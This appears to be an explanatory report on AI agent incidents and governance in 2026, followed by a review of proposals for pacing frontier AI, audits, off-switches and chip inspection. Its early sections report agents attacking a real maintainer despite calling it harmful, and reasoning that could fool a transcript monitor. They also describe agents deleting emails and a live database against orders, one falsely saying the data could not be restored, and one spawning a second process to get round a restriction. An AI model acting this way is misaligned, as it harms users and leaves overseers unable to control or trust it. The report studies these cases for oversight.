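In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much the agent's understanding of its situation affected its behaviour. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 facts stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

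With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet with all 16 it continued to attack in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Even at the observed 12 per cent, ten independent runs would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would usually give such an order in a prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

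Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what models said and did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Still, it suggests that interviewing a model about right and wrong, a common kind of safety test, may not show what the model does after hours of work on a hard task.

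Mythos 5 also often justified itself with bad arguments. For instance, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It weakens human oversight because a monitor that reads the reasoning finds an apparently innocent explanation. The researchers point to a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed earlier, in which the company's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

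### Agents in ordinary use

The clearest public case of a deployed agent ignoring a stop command involved one person's email. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directed alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to summarise its history, and by Yue's account the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued despite several messages from her phone telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end the program.

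Yue's agent did not need a goal of its own to do this. It had lost a limit through the same summarising process that AISI later manipulated in its replays, and messages telling it to stop did not affect the job in progress. Yue could switch it off locally because it was running on a computer in her home, but an agent on a stranger's server would have been harder to stop.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit similarly deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, even though its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan, measures that work whether or not the agent obeys.

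The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, mostly from posts on the social network X. Milli Chronicle (2026) reported that one agent, told not to alter some computer code, set up a second process to alter it. Such collections show that AI systems act against users' wishes outside laboratories, but not how often, because people are much more likely to post about an agent that deleted their email than about a session in which nothing went wrong.

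### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays of the AISI incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 dismissed real people as part of the exercise, and might have been more careful if it had believed the situation was real. Researchers therefore cannot assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

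Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often recognising a test affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, puts the figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 at 43 per cent of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether the awareness made the model safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

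Both July cases involved models without the filters that customers' versions have, so they are weak evidence of what a member of the public could make happen. But developers and testers routinely run their most capable models this way, so the worst lapses occurred in the strongest systems when they had the least filtering. Better containment would have prevented much of the damage without any change in the models.

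### Stopping is easier than noticing

In every documented case where the people who controlled an agent's computers tried to stop it by cutting its access or ending its process, they succeeded. This is strong evidence that people can stop today's agents, which mostly run on machines their operators can reach, but weaker evidence about future agents that might copy themselves elsewhere.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts,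 including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious. Such events therefore look rare, provided that the automated search can recognise them.

### Safe because they are limited

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In support of that argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It also says that their known behavioural faults are unlikely to do great harm, that severe hidden faults are very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably catch much of what remained.

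Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low for the models in use in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

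The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text or block its publication. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. If they are right, the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and developers are competing to make each new model more capable. Safeguards and training would then have to keep the risk low, which, in METR's judgement, they were not yet doing.

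## Can rules and agreements protect control from competition?

In race models, how much developers cut safety depends on what they gain by winning, what they know about one another and how many of them compete. Rules and agreements can change all three. A fine for carelessness changes the payoffs, an inspector who reports on companies' safeguards changes what developers know about one another, and a merger reduces the number of competitors.

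In the 2013 race model, the risk of disaster can fall sharply when fewer teams compete, which suggests that mergers could help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends safeguards for a single project to build AGI, including a division to track adversaries' progress and plan for crises such as an adversary building its own AGI, a theft of the model's weights or a power grab from inside the project. As these examples suggest, a merger would leave foreign rivals in the race and concentrate power. Most current proposals keep the rivals separate and try to change their incentives or what they know.

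### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, because AI was increasingly speeding up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

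He did not propose to stop training models. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about deception or cheating from the models of that time. Today's models give them plenty to study, so he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach a deal with authoritarian states.

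With the evaluators in place, a developer that slows down would no longer have to take its rivals' word that they were doing the same. Common limits would change companies' incentives, because any company that exceeded them would risk a penalty. But rivals who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government support.

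In his November sequel, Amodei outlined a law to put this into practice. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable. He also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the law, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

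Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Under the draft, according to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The proposals in the November essay go much further, but they are not yet in a bill.

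### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The most specific part of Amodei's proposed law is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A 90-day wait would allow this at most four times a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26 times. The rule would have little effect while each new generation takes many months to develop, but it would have more effect as development speeds up.

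Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it says it may lengthen over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between this wait and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these waits would delay two milestones:

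| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Estimates for the longer wait put the gain at less than half of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, even under the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

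Lifland also doubts that the United States can make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. He thinks that would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states, sees great benefits in AI, and believes companies can build it safely.

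They disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to control much more capable systems, which nobody knows how to measure. The length of the American lead is easier to estimate. CAISI's comparison of a Chinese open-weight model with an American one suggests about six months. If that is the true gap, a slowdown of a year or two would more than use up the lead, unless the United States could lengthen it or China slowed down too. Slowing the leader might also slow its followers, since some developers use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

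*How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, accepts that it may be good to start with domestic regulation before a treaty is in place.

### Should a leading competitor set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, and thinks his concern is genuine. But Karpf objects to letting the company winning the race design the remedy. Rules that require what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

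Karpf's more practical objection concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires them to and can punish them if they refuse. An evaluator at an AI company might earn a fraction of what the company's engineers earn, and would have good reason to want a job there. Karpf compares this to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed.

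Amodei's proposals may be right even if they are self-interested. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's case against misalignment, but that criticism did not force Anthropic to cancel a product. A law could make evaluators more independent by having a regulator choose them and pay them from a levy on all developers.

Many campaign groups want the government to set the standards too. In a letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

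### A deal with China

President Trump and many others fear that China will take the lead if American companies slow down. In response, Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips, stop its developers from distilling American models, and tighten security at American companies. He would also seek an agreement with China that would ban some dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and limit the use of AI to improve AI. The two countries could also agree to pause if the risks became too high.

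LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims conflict. China has fewer advanced chips, so its best hope of catching up is to find better algorithms, and AI can help with that research. If China agreed to limit such research while the United States withheld the chips, it would give up that hope and get little in return. Chinese commentators have called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic, and its restrictions make this view understandable.

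LawAI would have the United States keep its chip restrictions as leverage and lift them once China agreed to slow down. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to roughly equal numbers of weapons because neither would accept the other's dominance.

If the two sides were equally capable, it would be risky for the deal to break down later. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams that know each other's capability take no precautions. James Petrie proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, which would let the United States withdraw China's access if China cheated. But China would then depend on hardware that its rival could switch off, and its regulator was worried about this when it summoned Nvidia in 2025.

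Some critics want more countries involved in negotiating agreements. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that the UN General Assembly should start talks on verification, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should help set the standards. This would give smaller countries a say in risks that others impose on them, but any agreement would still depend on the few states that can build the most capable systems. The United States and China have taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

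### The White House Accord

The main federal response in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the whole arrangement.

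*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

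Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry for policing itself. Amodei called it only a start. Because the six companies made the same promise at the same time, keeping it puts none of them at much of a disadvantage to the others. But a company that breaks the promise pays no fine, so the reward for cutting corners is as large as before. Rivals also learn nothing from an audit unless somebody publishes the results.

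The Accord addresses the kind of conduct seen in July. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". None of the four layers requires the ability to shut a model down.

### Which laws would require a working off-switch?

Laws and bills differ more clearly on this point than on most others:

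| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it provides for stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies must report some incidents and risks |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Before the US Congress or in draft | The government could block a dangerous model |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024; originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay of 16 months or more | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it |
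| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | In force | Providers must stop generating illegal content when they discover it |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off-switch. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, override their decisions, and stop them in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The safe-state requirement addresses Yampolskiy's example of a car that obeys an order to stop in the middle of a motorway. Developers must also help overseers avoid the mistake Dratsch's radiologists made of trusting a system too readily.

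Article 14 applies to every company selling such a system in the EU, so a careful company does not lose business by including a stop control. But it probably would not cover the payments company's coding agent, or a model a developer uses only for its own research. It also does not apply to military systems, where the pressure to act without human approval is strongest.

Other articles of the EU law require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that developers may report too little because the law is unclear about which incidents count. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

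California's SB 53 has a similar gap. As LawAI explains, developers must give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report certain critical incidents, but the threshold is so high that the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not meet it. The law makes a company's published safety framework binding, but it sets no minimum standard for the framework and lets the company change it, so the law could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

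China's 2023 measures deal mainly with the content that services provide to the public. They do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, including unreleased models that a developer may use to build its next ones. A framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is voluntary.

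The FRONTIER Act began in Congress in July as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it would require audits and incident reports and set uniform national standards so that developers would not face differing state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version with two newer bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

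The FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

A licence requirement changes a developer's incentives far more than an audit does, because the developer gains little by rushing an unsafe model that it then cannot sell. But a licence that covers only release does not remove the advantage a company gets from using a new model to build the next one. The power to block a model also does not ensure that anyone can stop an agent already running on rented servers.

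The US government already has some of this power. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June executive order that told officials to design a framework for seeing models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary, but Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

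### A shared off-switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that states together build an off-switch for AI development, even before they agree to use it. States would need to know where the advanced chips are, keep them in places that inspectors can monitor, and have the legal and technical means to stop dangerous work there.

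This off-switch would cut off the computing power, so it would not depend on an AI system's corrigibility. It could also stop a stolen model if the thief ran it on monitored chips. But states would have to agree on who may use it. If any state could order a long halt, a state that was falling behind could use the switch to stop the leader. If every state had to consent, a single state could keep a dangerous project running by refusing. A treaty might let any state order a halt of a few weeks and require wider agreement to extend it. The controls would also be an attractive target for attackers.

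Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes building some controls into chips. A chip could refuse to connect to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also cap the speed at which it runs a model. Like Petrie's chips, it could need a new licence, but after a fixed amount of computing. The smaller each licence, the sooner regulators could stop a model by withholding the next one. A licence for an hour's work could leave a runaway agent running for most of that hour, whereas the thieves at Binance emptied five wallets in four minutes.

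### What could a state hide?

Inspectors would have to check both where the chips are and what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a record of every large training run. Inspectors take a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the records, and rerun small parts of the training to check the records.

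Sampling can work well when inspectors check chips that a state has declared. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre do forbidden work and all of those chips keep traces of it, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so they also need records from chip factories and other ways to find secret data centres.

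Large data centres are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses 1.4 megawatts and could sit in an ordinary industrial building, but a training run that takes 100 days on the large cluster would take 27 years on the small one.

Better algorithms would gradually make the small cluster more dangerous. If they cut the computing power required by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same run would take about a year on 1,000 chips. To last, an agreement would therefore have to lower its limits over time or restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a power station. A stolen or secretly kept copy of a finished model could also be run in a small building.

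### Capability and safeguards

Inspection makes developers more open, but in the 2013 race model, knowing rivals' capability can raise the risk of disaster. Inspectors could instead tell rivals what safeguards a developer uses, without revealing its capability.

An example that uses the 2013 paper's rules but does not appear in it shows why the difference matters. Suppose one team is 0.2 ahead of the other, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. To avoid being overtaken, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 and the weaker team 0.2. If both took complete precautions, the leader would expect 1 and the weaker team 0.5. But the weaker team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8, so neither team can rely on a promise to take complete precautions. If an inspector could see that cut and stop it, both teams would gain, even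 though each still knew the other's exact capability.

An inspector could tell rivals only whether a developer meets the agreed standard. The inspector would still have to know how capable the model is, because more capable models need stronger safeguards, and some of that information would leak out. For example, if a waiting period applies only to models that are much better than earlier ones, every rival would learn from the announcement of a wait that the developer has built such a model. A fixed wait for every new model would reveal less.

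Rivals also sometimes need to know about one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this knowledge helps to deter cheating. An inspector could meet most of that need by reporting that a developer had broken the speed limit, without describing what it had built.

Even information about safeguards needs some protection, since an attacker could use details of how a company's filters work or who can copy its weights. Inspectors who worked inside every leading developer would hold more of these secrets than any one company, so their computers would need at least as much protection as the developers'.
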